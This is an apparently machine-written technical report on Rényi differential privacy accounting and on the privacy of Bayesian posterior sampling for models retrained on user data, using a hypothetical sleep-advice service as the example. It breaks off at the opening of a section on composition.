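# Rényi differential privacy accounting for AI systems that keep learning from user data

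## How differential privacy measures what a learning system reveals

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for limiting what the output of a computation, such as a published statistic or a trained machine-learning model, reveals about any one person in the data. Rényi differential privacy is a variant suited to systems that release one output after another. It assigns each release a number, and the sum of these numbers bounds what the whole series reveals about any one person. Keeping this total is called privacy accounting.

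A service that gives advice on sleep and medication might retrain its model at the end of every month on the records its users have entered. It publishes each new version for anyone to query and keeps the older versions online. One user, Ada, enters her record in March. Nobody outside the company sees that record, but an observer can put the same questions to the February and March versions and compare the answers, then repeat this in April and May. Each difference between versions is evidence about what changed in the data. How much can someone who compares every version learn about Ada's record?

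### Neighbouring datasets and privacy loss

A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes private data and releases an output. In the example, it is one month's retraining together with publication. If retraining always turned the same records into the same model, an observer who knew every record but Ada's could train one model with her record and one without it, then compare both with the published model to learn whether her record was used. Geumlek, Song and Chaudhuri (2017) state the general condition in *Rényi Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Posterior Sampling* that a differentially private mechanism cannot be deterministic.

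The definition compares how the mechanism behaves on two neighbouring datasets, which differ in one protected unit, here one record. Under the add-or-remove (or "unbounded") convention, one dataset contains Ada's record and the other lacks it. Under the replace-one (or "bounded") convention, both datasets have the same size, but one has a different record in place of Ada's. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so if adding or removing one record changes the mechanism's output probabilities by at most a factor of e^ε, replacing one may change them by a factor of up to e^(2ε). Two services that both advertise ε = 1 may therefore offer different guarantees, and neither guarantee covers all the records of a person who contributed many.

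For a given output o, the privacy loss is the logarithm of how much likelier that output is under one dataset D than under its neighbour D′:

Z = log( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] )

In *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, Bun and Steinke (2016) explain that a positive privacy loss Z means the output fits D better, a negative Z means it fits D′ better, and zero means it fits both equally well. Z is random because the mechanism's output is random. Randomised response, an old survey technique, is a simple example. Suppose Ada answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. Either answer is three times likelier under one truth than under the other, so the loss is log 3, about 1.10, when she answers truthfully, and −1.10 when she does not.

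A mechanism satisfies pure ε-differential privacy if Z never exceeds ε, for any pair of neighbours. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, introduced the definition along with a recipe for meeting it: work out the sensitivity of the quantity, which is the most that one record can change it, and add random noise in proportion. A looser form leaves room for rare exceptions. A mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of outputs and every pair of neighbours,

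Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

### What ε means for an observer

Suppose the observer knows every record except Ada's and wants to know whether hers is in the data. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds after seeing an output are the odds beforehand multiplied by e^Z. Privacy loss is thus exactly the shift in the observer's log odds. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, states the pure guarantee in this form: the evidence moves the odds between two neighbouring datasets by at most a factor e^ε, whatever the observer believed before. An observer who started with probability p can end no higher than

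1 / (1 + e^(−ε) · (1 − p)/p),

an inequality that *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) runs backwards, from a tolerable gain in guessing to the ε that secures it. Some values:

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 2.7% |
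| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% | 36% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 0.5, the observer remains very unsure even after seeing the most revealing output the mechanism can produce. At ε = 10, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, so an observer who thought there was a 1% chance that Ada was in the data could become almost certain that she was. These are upper limits, and an actual attack on a model may reveal far less. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, note that the values of ε recommended in the literature are below 1, but practitioners use larger ones.

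An observer who knows all records but one is a deliberate worst case. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, use the same one because limits that hold against this observer also hold against every weaker one. They work with replace-one neighbours, which are datasets that differ by swapping one record for another, so the question "is Ada in the data?" becomes "is this record Ada's or somebody else's?"

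An (ε, δ) guarantee means roughly "ε, except with probability δ". More precisely, Sørensen and colleagues prove that for any ε′ larger than ε, the loss stays between −ε′ and ε′ except with probability at most δ(1 + e^(−ε′)) / (1 − e^(ε−ε′)). With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the loss exceeds 2 in absolute value with probability at most 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, and exceeds 1.1 with probability at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is fourteen times δ. In their simulations of Gaussian noise, the bounds on belief failed several orders of magnitude less often than the theoretical limit permits.

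A more troubling problem is that (ε, δ) differential privacy doesn't limit how much a mechanism can reveal in the exceptional cases that δ allows. Mironov distinguishes a mechanism whose protection weakens by degrees, a little worse with probability δ/2 and worse again with probability δ/4, from one that exposes the secret outright with probability δ. The same (ε, δ) statement can describe both. For example, a mechanism that picks one of N users at random and publishes that user's full record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N, even though it violates someone's privacy every time. This is why the standard advice is to set δ far below 1/N.

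### Rényi divergence and the order α

Mironov's alternative was to bound an average of the loss that gives large losses extra weight. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 between two distributions P and Q is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[ (P(x)/Q(x))^α ], with x drawn from Q.

If P is the distribution of outputs on D and Q the distribution on D′, the same quantity is a function of the privacy loss, as Geumlek and colleagues write it:

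D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[ e^((α−1)Z) ], with outputs drawn from P.

A mechanism satisfies (α, τ)-Rényi differential privacy, or RDP, if this divergence is at most τ for every pair of neighbours. Most papers write ε for the bound, but this report uses τ to distinguish it from the ε in the earlier definition. The divergence is not symmetric, so the bound must hold for both orderings of D and D′.

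The order α sets how much weight rare, large losses receive. As α falls towards 1, the divergence approaches the mean of Z, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As α grows without limit, the divergence approaches the largest value Z can take, and bounding that value gives pure differential privacy again. For Ada's randomised answer, the divergence is 0.55 near order 1, 0.85 at order 2 and 1.07 at order 10, approaching the worst case of 1.10 at higher orders. A mechanism has a divergence at every order, and the resulting curve describes the mechanism much more fully than a single number does.

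RDP rules out the mechanism that publishes a random user's record, because the exponential weights large losses so heavily. With probability 1/N, that mechanism releases Ada's record, which could not happen on the dataset without her. The loss is then infinite, and so is the divergence at every order above 1. Mironov therefore argues that RDP, even with very weak parameters, never permits a total breach that leaves no uncertainty.

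Unlike pure differential privacy, RDP does not limit the change in every event's probability by the same factor. In Mironov's example, with α = 10 and τ = 0.1, an event with probability 0.5 on one dataset has a probability between 0.419 and 0.586 on the neighbouring one, but a one-in-a-million event may have a probability anywhere from 0.195 to 4.36 in a million. A person worried about a rare harm therefore has to estimate how rare it is before judging how much participation adds to the risk, and Mironov concedes that this makes RDP's guarantee harder to apply than the pure one.

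Bun and Steinke had published a closely related definition, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), the year before. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP if D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ρα for every α above 1, so a single number ρ bounds the whole curve by a straight line. The privacy loss then behaves at worst roughly like a normal variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, and the chance that it exceeds ρ + λ is at most e^(−λ²/(4ρ)). Any ε-differentially private mechanism satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2. RDP is less demanding because it applies to one order at a time, so it can describe mechanisms whose divergence is finite at some orders and infinite at others.

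### A worked case: Gaussian noise

Suppose the sleep service also publishes, each month, the number of users who reported insomnia. One record changes that count by at most 1, so its sensitivity is 1. The Gaussian mechanism adds a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For two normal distributions with the same σ and means μ apart, Mironov's calculation gives a divergence of αμ²/(2σ²). At sensitivity 1 that is

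τ(α) = α/(2σ²),

a straight line in α, and so zCDP with ρ = 1/(2σ²). The neighbour convention enters through μ. If the service published a sum of scores between −1 and 1 instead of a count, adding or removing a record would shift the sum by at most 1 but replacing one could shift it by 2, and the same noise would then carry four times the Rényi bound.

The calculation also matters for private training. The standard algorithm, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits how much each record can change the model at each step and then adds Gaussian noise to the step.

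Let σ be 5. Then τ(α) = α/50, and the privacy loss between two datasets whose counts differ by 1 is itself normal, with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.2. About two outputs in three leave an observer who began at 50% somewhere between 45% and 55%. To express this as an (ε, δ) guarantee one needs the tail of the loss, and Markov's inequality supplies it: since the average of e^((α−1)Z) is at most e^((α−1)τ), the chance that Z exceeds ε is at most e^((α−1)(τ−ε)). Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives Mironov's conversion,

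ε = τ + log(1/δ)/(α − 1).

With δ = 10⁻⁵, log(1/δ) is 11.51. Order 2 gives ε = 0.04 + 11.51 = 11.55, which is too large to be useful. Order 10 gives 0.20 + 1.28 = 1.48, order 25 gives 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, and order 100 gives 2.12. The result falls and then rises because the second term dominates at low orders and the first term, τ, dominates at high orders. All of these bounds hold for the same mechanism, so the operator may report the smallest and state that the noisy count satisfies (0.98, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy. A coarse search over orders is enough. In a test with up to 100 rounds of mixed mechanisms, Mironov found that a fixed list of thirteen orders did almost as well as the best order chosen freely.

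Tighter conversions exist. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, prove one that improves on Mironov's at every order,

ε = τ + [ log(1/δ) + (α − 1) · log(1 − 1/α) − log α ] / (α − 1),

and for the noisy count it brings 0.98 down to 0.79. They also compared it with an optimal formula by Asoodeh and others, which gave very similar results but proved numerically unstable at small δ. Skipping the Rényi step altogether and computing from the exact distribution of the loss gives about 0.73.

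Part of that remaining gap comes from RDP itself. A trade-off curve describes a mechanism's privacy exactly. For each false-alarm rate, it gives the lowest miss rate that any test for Ada's presence can achieve. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (Riess, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best way to convert an RDP curve to a trade-off curve is to take the strongest bound over all orders at each point. No rule that uses only the RDP curve can do uniformly better. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) addresses a corresponding problem for zCDP.

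How much accuracy is lost in practice depends on what the operator reports at the end. RDP is good for tracking privacy loss during training but rather poor for reporting the final guarantee. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) examined a DP-SGD run of 2,000 steps from published work on image classification. Its exact trade-off curve implies that a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a given record was in the training data, can catch at most 61% of members at a 10% false-alarm rate. Someone who knew only the run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ would have to allow for 99.95%. Gomez and colleagues also measured how far each summary of the run was from the exact curve. The single (ε, δ) pair was off by 21.7%, the full RDP curve by 20.8%, and a one-number summary that matches the curve to a Gaussian test by 0.1%.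 They also warn against comparing values of ε stated at different δ, because a realistic mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

All these formulas assume noise drawn with perfect precision, but computers round numbers. Canonne and colleagues cite Mironov's earlier demonstration that the low-order digits of a carelessly generated output can reveal the value without the noise. They propose drawing whole-number noise exactly from a discrete version of the normal distribution, which has the same zCDP guarantee as the continuous one.

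### What the bound covers

Once the service has published a version under an RDP bound, further computation on that version cannot weaken the bound unless it uses the private records again. This is the post-processing property. Mironov proves it for RDP, and Bun and Steinke prove it for zCDP; an earlier form of concentrated differential privacy, by Dwork and Rothblum, lacked it. The public can therefore query the sleep service's March version a million times, or copy and analyze it, and the bound on what March's release reveals about Ada stays the same. *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) makes the same observation about a model consisting of one random draw of its parameters. The draw's privacy guarantee covers any number of predictions made from it. Retraining in April reads the records again, so it needs its own bound, and the total grows by the composition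 rule.

The bound covers only what an observer learns because a person's data was used. Suppose the March version shows that people who take a certain pair of medicines usually sleep badly, and a colleague knows that Ada takes both. The colleague now has good reason to think that Ada sleeps badly, but would have the same reason if she had never used the service, so differential privacy does not count this as a loss. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) describes a breach as a case where an observer would reach different conclusions about a person depending on whether the computation used that person's data. *Modeling Privacy Erosion* (Shokri, 2021) makes the same distinction for machine learning, defining leakage as what one can infer about members of the training set beyond what can be inferred from the underlying population.

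*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) describes such generalisable knowledge as a complication for interpreting ε in terms of belief, because an ordinary observer's change of mind about Ada combines what her record revealed with what everybody's records revealed. The observer in the table of odds already knows all the other records, so the whole shift comes from hers. Pathiraja and Reiter instead compare the odds of learning a sensitive fact about a person who is in the data with the odds if that person had stayed out. An organisation can then decide how much participation may increase this risk. In their illustration, it tolerates a doubling where the adversary learns nothing from participation alone, and up to a tenfold rise where the adversary initially thought participants ten times less likely to have the sensitive trait.

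Their calculation assumes that the adversary's beliefs about everyone else do not depend on whether Ada took part or what she entered. They consider this reasonable for a large dataset but doubtful for a small one or one whose records depend on each other. If Ada's brother also uses the service and shares her condition, his record reveals something about her whether or not she enters her own. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) does not assume that records are independent, and derives comparative guarantees of this kind for pure differential privacy, zCDP and RDP.

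## What one draw from a Bayesian posterior reveals

The insomnia count is private because the operator adds noise to it. A Bayesian model already has a source of randomness, because it describes an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. A service can publish one random sample from that distribution instead of a best estimate. In many models, such a sample satisfies some form of differential privacy without added noise, though the strength of the guarantee often depends more on the model's starting assumptions than on the number of users.

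Suppose the sleep service wants to estimate θ, the share of people with insomnia, from its users' yes-or-no answers. The prior is a distribution over θ that expresses what the service assumes before it looks at any records. The likelihood p(x|θ) is the probability of a record x if the true share is θ, so a yes has likelihood θ and a no has 1 − θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of every record and rescales the product so that it sums to one. The result is the posterior,

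p(θ|D) = p(θ) · p(x₁|θ) · … · p(xₙ|θ) / p(D),

where the rescaling constant p(D) is the marginal likelihood. The usual prior for yes-or-no records is a Beta distribution, whose parameters a and b act like a imaginary yes answers and b imaginary no answers. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats all values of θ alike. If 38 of 100 users answer yes, it turns into the posterior Beta(39, 63), with a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

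The service might publish a draw from the posterior, say θ = 0.41, or it might publish the posterior itself or its mean. The posterior and its mean are fixed functions of the data, so publishing either carries no privacy guarantee. Someone who knows the other 99 answers can work out that the mean is 39/102 if Ada answered yes and 38/102 if she answered no, and so learn her answer from the published mean. Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling*, therefore answer all queries from a set of posterior draws and never from the posterior itself. Larger models often have no formula for drawing from the posterior exactly, so software approximates a draw through a long series of random steps. Theorems about exact draws do not cover the approximate draw that the service then publishes.

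### Bounded likelihoods

The earliest guarantees come from comparing the posterior density of the published value θ on two datasets that differ only in Ada's record. In the ratio of the two densities, the prior and the likelihoods of all the other records cancel. This leaves the likelihood of Ada's record divided by that of its replacement, times the ratio of the two rescaling constants. If the log-likelihoods of the two records never differ by more than L at any θ, each of these factors is at most e^L, so the privacy loss never exceeds 2L. Dimitrakakis and colleagues use this argument to prove pure differential privacy with ε = 2L. *Privacy for Free* (Wang, Fienberg and Smola, 2015) assumes that no log-likelihood exceeds B in absolute value, so two of them can differ by at most 2B, which gives ε = 4B.

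The insomnia survey violates the assumption. At θ = 0 a yes has probability zero, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity and no finite L or B exists. Dimitrakakis and colleagues offer a weaker condition, which requires only that the prior put very little weight on the values of θ where the likelihood is steep. The guarantee is also weaker. It limits how much the probability of any event can change, which is in effect a δ with ε = 0. One factor in this limit is the ratio of the highest likelihood to the marginal likelihood. With a Beta(2, 2) prior and 100 users who all answer no, that ratio is 1,751 and the limit is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

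The privacy is also not entirely "free" because the service loses accuracy by publishing a posterior draw instead of the mean. Wang and colleagues show that, in large samples from well-behaved models, one draw has twice the variance of the best available estimator.

### The exact divergence

Zhou and Liu replace these worst-case factors with an exact formula. Let c(θ) be the log-likelihood of Ada's record minus that of its replacement, or simply the log-likelihood of her record if the neighbouring dataset lacks it. The privacy loss of a draw θ is

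Z = c(θ) + log( p(D′)/p(D) ).

Only c(θ) is random. The other term is a constant, and it equals the logarithm of the average of e^(−c(θ)) over the posterior P computed from D. Substituting both into the definition of Rényi divergence gives

D_α(P‖Q) = log E[e^(−c(θ))] + 1/(α − 1) · log E[e^((α−1)c(θ))], with θ drawn from P,

where Q is the posterior computed from D′. Two averages of one record's likelihood ratio therefore determine the whole divergence. Everyone else's records enter only through P. If they pin θ down so tightly that c(θ) hardly varies, the two terms nearly cancel and the draw reveals almost nothing about Ada.

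An RDP guarantee must hold for every pair of neighbours, so proving one requires bounding the two averages over all possible datasets. When c(θ) always lies in an interval of width Δ, Zhou and Liu obtain a bound for each order, and these bounds rise towards Δ as the order grows. The table applies the successive results to the insomnia survey, assuming the service forbids values of θ near 0 and 1.

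| Permitted θ | ε by Wang and colleagues (4B) | ε by Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2L) | Rényi bound at order 2, by Zhou and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 18.4 | 9.19 | 7.80 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 9.21 | 4.39 | 3.03 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 4.82 | 1.69 | 0.65 |

The unmodified draw reaches an ε as low as 1.69 only if the service assumes that between 30% and 70% of people have insomnia. Adding more users does not lower ε.

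If c(θ) is unbounded but its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with variance w, the divergence is at most αw/2. This is a zCDP guarantee with ρ = w/2, the same as for added Gaussian noise. Whether the tails are that light depends on the model, and the results differ greatly across the following cases.

### Yes-or-no answers under a Beta prior

Geumlek and colleagues prove that if the service drops the limits on θ and uses a Beta(a, b) prior, a posterior draw has a finite Rényi bound if and only if the order is below 1 + min(a, b). No finite bound holds at higher orders, so the draw cannot satisfy pure differential privacy.

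The problem arises when all users give the same answer. Suppose all n users, including Ada, answer yes, and the prior is uniform. The posterior is Beta(n + 1, 1). If Ada had answered no, it would be Beta(n, 2), whose density falls to zero as θ approaches 1. The ratio of the first density to the second is θ/(n(1 − θ)), which grows without limit as θ approaches 1, so a draw very close to 1 is strong evidence that everyone answered yes. The Rényi divergence, which averages a power of this ratio, is finite only for orders below 2. Adding users does not remove this limit, because a larger dataset can also be unanimous.

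The restriction to orders below 2 makes ε large when the operator converts the Rényi bound to an (ε, δ) guarantee. Mironov's rule adds log(1/δ)/(α − 1) to the bound. At δ = 10⁻⁶, this term is 13.8 at order 2 and larger at every lower order. Under the tighter rule of Canonne and colleagues, the operator could not report an ε below 12.4 even if the divergence were zero. The actual divergence goes to infinity as the order approaches 2. When it is included, the best order is about 1.94 and ε is about 16.2.

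Much of this leakage is real, not an artefact of the Rényi method. For the unanimous dataset, the exact distribution of the loss gives an ε of about 13.1 at δ = 10⁻⁶, and no accounting method can certify a smaller ε at that δ. This large ε comes from very rare draws that are extremely revealing. The loss is usually much smaller. When Ada answers yes along with everyone else, it averages 0.58 and exceeds 3 in about 5% of draws.

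If a service has 38 yes answers among 100, the order-2 divergence between its posterior, Beta(39, 63), and the posterior with Ada's answer flipped is only 0.042. But differential privacy requires a bound that holds for every dataset, and a bound computed from the private answers would itself reveal something about them. Sampling from the posterior therefore does not provide privacy for free in the simplest Bayesian model with its most common prior.

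### Tempering the data and strengthening the prior

Geumlek and colleagues propose two fixes. Their diffused posterior, also known as tempering, multiplies each record's contribution by a factor r below 1, so that 100 users count as 100r. Their concentrated posterior leaves the data unchanged and divides the prior's parameters by a factor m below 1, which adds imaginary answers. In the Beta model, the limit on the orders rises to 1 + min(a, b)/r for the diffused posterior and 1 + min(a, b)/m for the concentrated one. Either method can reach any chosen Rényi bound at any chosen order if the factor is small enough. An operator can find the factor by repeated halving, and for yes-or-no data must check at most four pairs of posteriors for each trial value.

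With a uniform prior and a factor of 0.1, orders up to 11 become usable and the floor on ε falls to between 1.0 and 1.4, depending on the conversion. Tempering and strengthening the prior degrade the estimate in different ways. Suppose 20 of 100 users answer yes. The ordinary posterior has a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Tempering gives Beta(3, 9), with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Strengthening the prior gives Beta(30, 90), with the same mean of 0.25 but a standard deviation of 0.04. Both methods pull the estimate towards one half. Tempering also triples the spread of the draw, while strengthening the prior leaves the spread about the same, so the draw looks precise even though the prior has shifted its mean.

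Wang and colleagues achieve pure differential privacy at any ε by tempering, which multiplies the log-likelihood by ε/4B. In large samples, the variance of the draw is then 1 + 4B/ε times the minimum possible. For θ between 0.01 and 0.99 and ε = 1, the variance is 19.4 times the minimum.

Adding ordinary noise can work better than either repair. In a simulation with a Beta(6, 12) prior and 38 yes answers among 100, Geumlek and colleagues compared both repairs with a method that adds Gaussian noise to the number of yes answers and computes a posterior from the result. At order 2, the repaired samplers matched the true posterior exactly once the permitted bound was loose enough to allow unmodified sampling, while the noise-adding method always retained some noise. At order 15, which is above this prior's limit of 7, the repaired samplers never matched the true posterior, however loose the bound,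 but the noise-adding method kept getting closer to it as the bound loosened.

A strong prior does less harm when it is accurate. Geumlek and colleagues suggest building it from records that are no longer sensitive, such as an old dataset whose privacy requirements have lapsed. This improves both the estimate and the privacy guarantee.

### The mean of a bell curve

Privacy for free does much better when the service estimates an average. Let users report their hours of sleep, which the model treats as normal around an unknown mean θ with known standard deviation σ. Let the prior on θ be normal with standard deviation s. The posterior is normal with variance σ²/ω, where

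ω = n + σ²/s².

The term σ²/s² is the number of records that the prior is worth. If all reports lie in an interval of length 2kσ, replacing one of them moves the posterior mean by at most 2kσ/ω and leaves the variance unchanged. Two normal distributions with the same variance are the case already worked out for the noisy count, and the divergence is at most

τ(α) = 2k²α/ω,

the bound that Zhou and Liu prove. It holds at every order and shrinks as n grows. The randomness of the draw shrinks too, but only with the square root of ω, whereas the influence of one record shrinks with ω itself.

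Suppose reports range from 4 to 12 hours, σ is one hour and s is one hour, so that k = 4. At δ = 10⁻⁶ and with Mironov's conversion, one draw has ε = 4.5 with 100 users, 1.36 with 1,000 and 0.42 with 10,000, without added noise or tempering. The service must still enforce the range, since one unbounded report could move the mean arbitrarily far.

Under the add-or-remove convention, removing a record lowers ω by one, so the posterior becomes slightly wider as well as shifting. The change in width is a signal even if Ada's report equals the posterior mean exactly. The divergence from the posterior with Ada to the one without her is finite at every order. In the other direction it is infinite at every order from ω upwards, because the wider distribution has heavier tails. An RDP guarantee must cover both directions, so only orders below ω are available. This restriction matters with five users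 and a vague prior, but hardly matters with 10,000 users.

### Regression, where more data may not help

Regression models predict an outcome from a person's characteristics, for instance hours of sleep from age and medication. Let x be the vector of Ada's characteristics, of length at most R, and give the coefficients a normal prior with standard deviation s. In linear regression under the add-or-remove convention, Zhou and Liu find the same lopsided divergence as for the mean, but in place of ω stands a quantity that depends on how unusual Ada is. If she is the only user who takes a certain drug, hers is the only record that bears on its effect, and the other n − 1 contribute nothing. A guarantee that covers such a person can use only orders below

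1 + σ²/(s²R²),

whatever the number of users. With σ = s and R = 1 this limit is 2, and the operator is back at the floor of 12 to 14 that the uniform Beta prior produced. In both models the limit is one plus a measure of how strong the prior is relative to a single record.

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as insomnia, from the same characteristics. Here every order is available, because changing Ada's coefficients by a small amount can change the log-likelihood of her record only in proportion, by at most R times the change. Zhou and Liu's bound for replacing a whole record is

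τ(α) = 2αR²s²,

and for adding or removing one it is a quarter of that. With R = s = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, these convert to ε of 12.5 and 5.8. The number of users appears in neither.

When the model estimates a mean, more data protect Ada because each record adds a fixed amount of precision to the posterior, so adding or removing one record among many changes it little. In a logistic regression, a record adds almost no precision where the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, because the logistic curve is flat there. Some datasets and coefficients put every record in that flat region, so a proof can rely only on the prior's precision, 1/s². If an operator could show that the records always contribute at least a precision K(n), 1/s² could be replaced by 1/s² + K(n) and the bound would shrink. That requires an assumption about the data, which differential privacy normally avoids.

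Geumlek and colleagues had published a bound of this kind with n in the denominator. The n comes from their prior, which has variance 1/(nβ) for a fixed β and so tightens as the dataset grows. With the β of 0.001 that they used in experiments, their bound converts to ε = 7.0 for the 2,784 training records of an abalone dataset and 1.9 for the 32,561 of a census dataset, both at δ = 10⁻⁶. They also prove that for every n there are neighbouring datasets whose divergence exceeds (α − 1)R²s²/2 at all sufficiently high orders. The missing n is therefore not just a weakness of the proof, although the result leaves open whether a large dataset helps at the moderate orders that give the best ε.

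Both repairs also work here, but at different rates. Halving the weight of the data divides the Rényi bound by four, while halving the prior variance only halves the bound. In tests on three real datasets, tempering gave a lower error than strengthening the prior at every privacy level. Both outperformed the method of Wang and colleagues, as expected, because that method meets the stricter standard of pure differential privacy.

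### Drawing a whole function

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, such as the pollution level at every point in a city. In this example, one posterior draw is a complete pollution map. *Differential Privacy of Gaussian Process Posterior Sampling* (Maciazek, 2026) gives the first Rényi bound for releasing such a draw when both the readings and the places where people took them are private.

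The draw leaks information in two ways. A reading shifts the posterior mean, as in the earlier models. It also lowers the uncertainty near the sensor, so sampled maps vary less there, which indicates where the sensors are. Earlier work mostly treated sensor locations as public, which removes the second leak.

Four quantities enter the bound. Let σ be the scale of the prior and r² the variance of the measurement noise divided by σ². Let V be the largest share of the prior variance that can remain anywhere once the model has seen the n − 1 records that the neighbours have in common, and let Δ be the most that replacing one record can move the posterior mean, in a suitable norm. With v = V/r², the divergence is at most

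−log(1 − α(α−1)v²/(1+v)) / (2(α−1)) + (α/2) · (1+v)/(1−(α−1)v) · (Δ/σ)²

for orders below 1 + r²/V. The second term covers the mean. An operator can make it as small as desired by raising σ while holding r fixed, which makes the draws more variable. The first term covers the covariance and does not contain σ. Maciazek proves that this leak has a positive minimum whatever the value of n, so extra randomness alone cannot remove it. Only a larger r can, which means treating the readings as noisier and smoothing the map more. The limit on the orders has the familiar form too: with r = 1 and V = 1, it is 2.

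Maciazek measured how privacy affects accuracy in a task where the model had to mark the region where an unknown function exceeds a threshold, using 100 noisy readings. With settings chosen purely for accuracy, ε was 2,460 when the noise was about a tenth as strong as the signal, and still 22 when it was one and a half times as strong. Holding ε below 9 at δ = 10⁻³ raised the prediction loss by 116% in the low-noise case and by 5.9% in the high-noise case. Noisy data need heavy smoothing anyway, so privacy requires little more. The privacy target was lenient, since ε = 9 is a weak guarantee and this δ is only ten times smaller than 1/n.

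Maciazek also proves that ε and the error of the draw can both go to zero as n grows, provided that the readings stay within fixed bounds and r grows with n at a rate between n^(3/8) and n^(1/2). As in logistic regression with a tightening prior, the guarantee improves because the operator smooths more as data accumulate. The bound also requires choosing the kernel (the rule for how values at different places correlate), r and σ without using the private records. Tuning them on those records is a separate release with its own privacy loss.

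### Samplers that stop early, and neural networks

The results so far assume exact draws. The Beta and normal posteriors permit them, but for logistic regression and most larger models the software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It starts from some parameter values, changes them in many small random steps and publishes the final values. The distribution of these values approaches the posterior as the number of steps grows. Foulds, Geumlek and colleagues (2016), in *On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis*, warn that the privacy of an exact draw does not automatically carry over to an approximate one. In their logistic regression experiments, Geumlek and colleagues ran a sampler with 1,000 warm-up steps, expected its output to be close to the posterior and left the analysis of its privacy to future work.

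Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, put a price on the gap. Suppose an exact draw is (ε, δ)-differentially private and the sampler's output distribution is within β of the posterior, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than β. The output is then private with the same ε and with

δ + β(e^ε + 1).

If the service accepts an extra 10⁻⁶ of δ, then on every possible dataset the sampler must come within 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ of the posterior at ε = 1, and within 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at ε = 9. The usual convergence checks cannot establish this because they use only one run on the data at hand. The Rényi bound no longer holds under the approximation, because an event of tiny probability can still have a very large privacy loss.

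Stopping the sampler early also does not solve the problem when the posterior is not private. Bertazzi and colleagues prove that if the sampler's output meets a given (ε, δ) guarantee and the posterior does not, then the output must be measurably far from the posterior on some dataset. An operator who runs the sampler long enough to get accurate draws therefore loses the guarantee.

A privacy guarantee can hold whether or not the chain has converged if it accounts for the sampler's own steps. *Differentially Private Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Heikkilä, Jälkö and colleagues, 2019) does this for samplers that propose a move and then accept or reject it at random, by bounding the Rényi privacy loss of each such decision. The drawback is that these losses add up over what may be thousands of steps.

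For a neural network, bounding the likelihood is the easier half of the problem. If every probability a classifier outputs is kept between 0.01 and 0.99, the argument behind the 2L bound gives ε = 9.19, whatever the size of the network. Multiplying each log-likelihood by 0.11 lowers ε to about 1. Each record then counts for about a ninth of its normal weight, which a service with many users might accept. Bounding the likelihood is harder for a language model because the log-likelihood of a text is a sum over its words, so the bound grows with the length of the text.

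Sampling is the harder part because the posterior over a network's weights typically has many separate peaks, and a proof would have to show that the sampler gets within about 10⁻⁷ of the posterior on every dataset. The more promising approach is to analyze the privacy of the sampling algorithm instead of the posterior. Langevin algorithms follow the slope of the log-posterior and add Gaussian noise at each step, much as DP-SGD does. Wang and colleagues showed that a version using random subsets of the data is (ε, δ)-differentially private if its steps are small enough. Bertazzi and colleagues proved Rényi bounds for Langevin algorithms without requiring the log-posterior to have a single peak. The bound does not grow with the number of steps if the service releases only the final parameters, but it grows in proportion to that number if the service releases the parameters from every step.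 These guarantees apply to the training algorithm, so they hold even if the published model is a poor sample from the posterior.

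## How the loss adds up over repeated updates

After a year of monthly releases, an observer can compare twelve posterior draws. Their combined privacy loss is simple to bound because, at any fixed order α, the Rényi bounds for the separate releases add. If January's release has a divergence of at most τ₁ and February's at most τ₂, the pair has a divergence of at most τ₁ + τ₂, even when the service builds February's model on January's.

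### Why the bounds add

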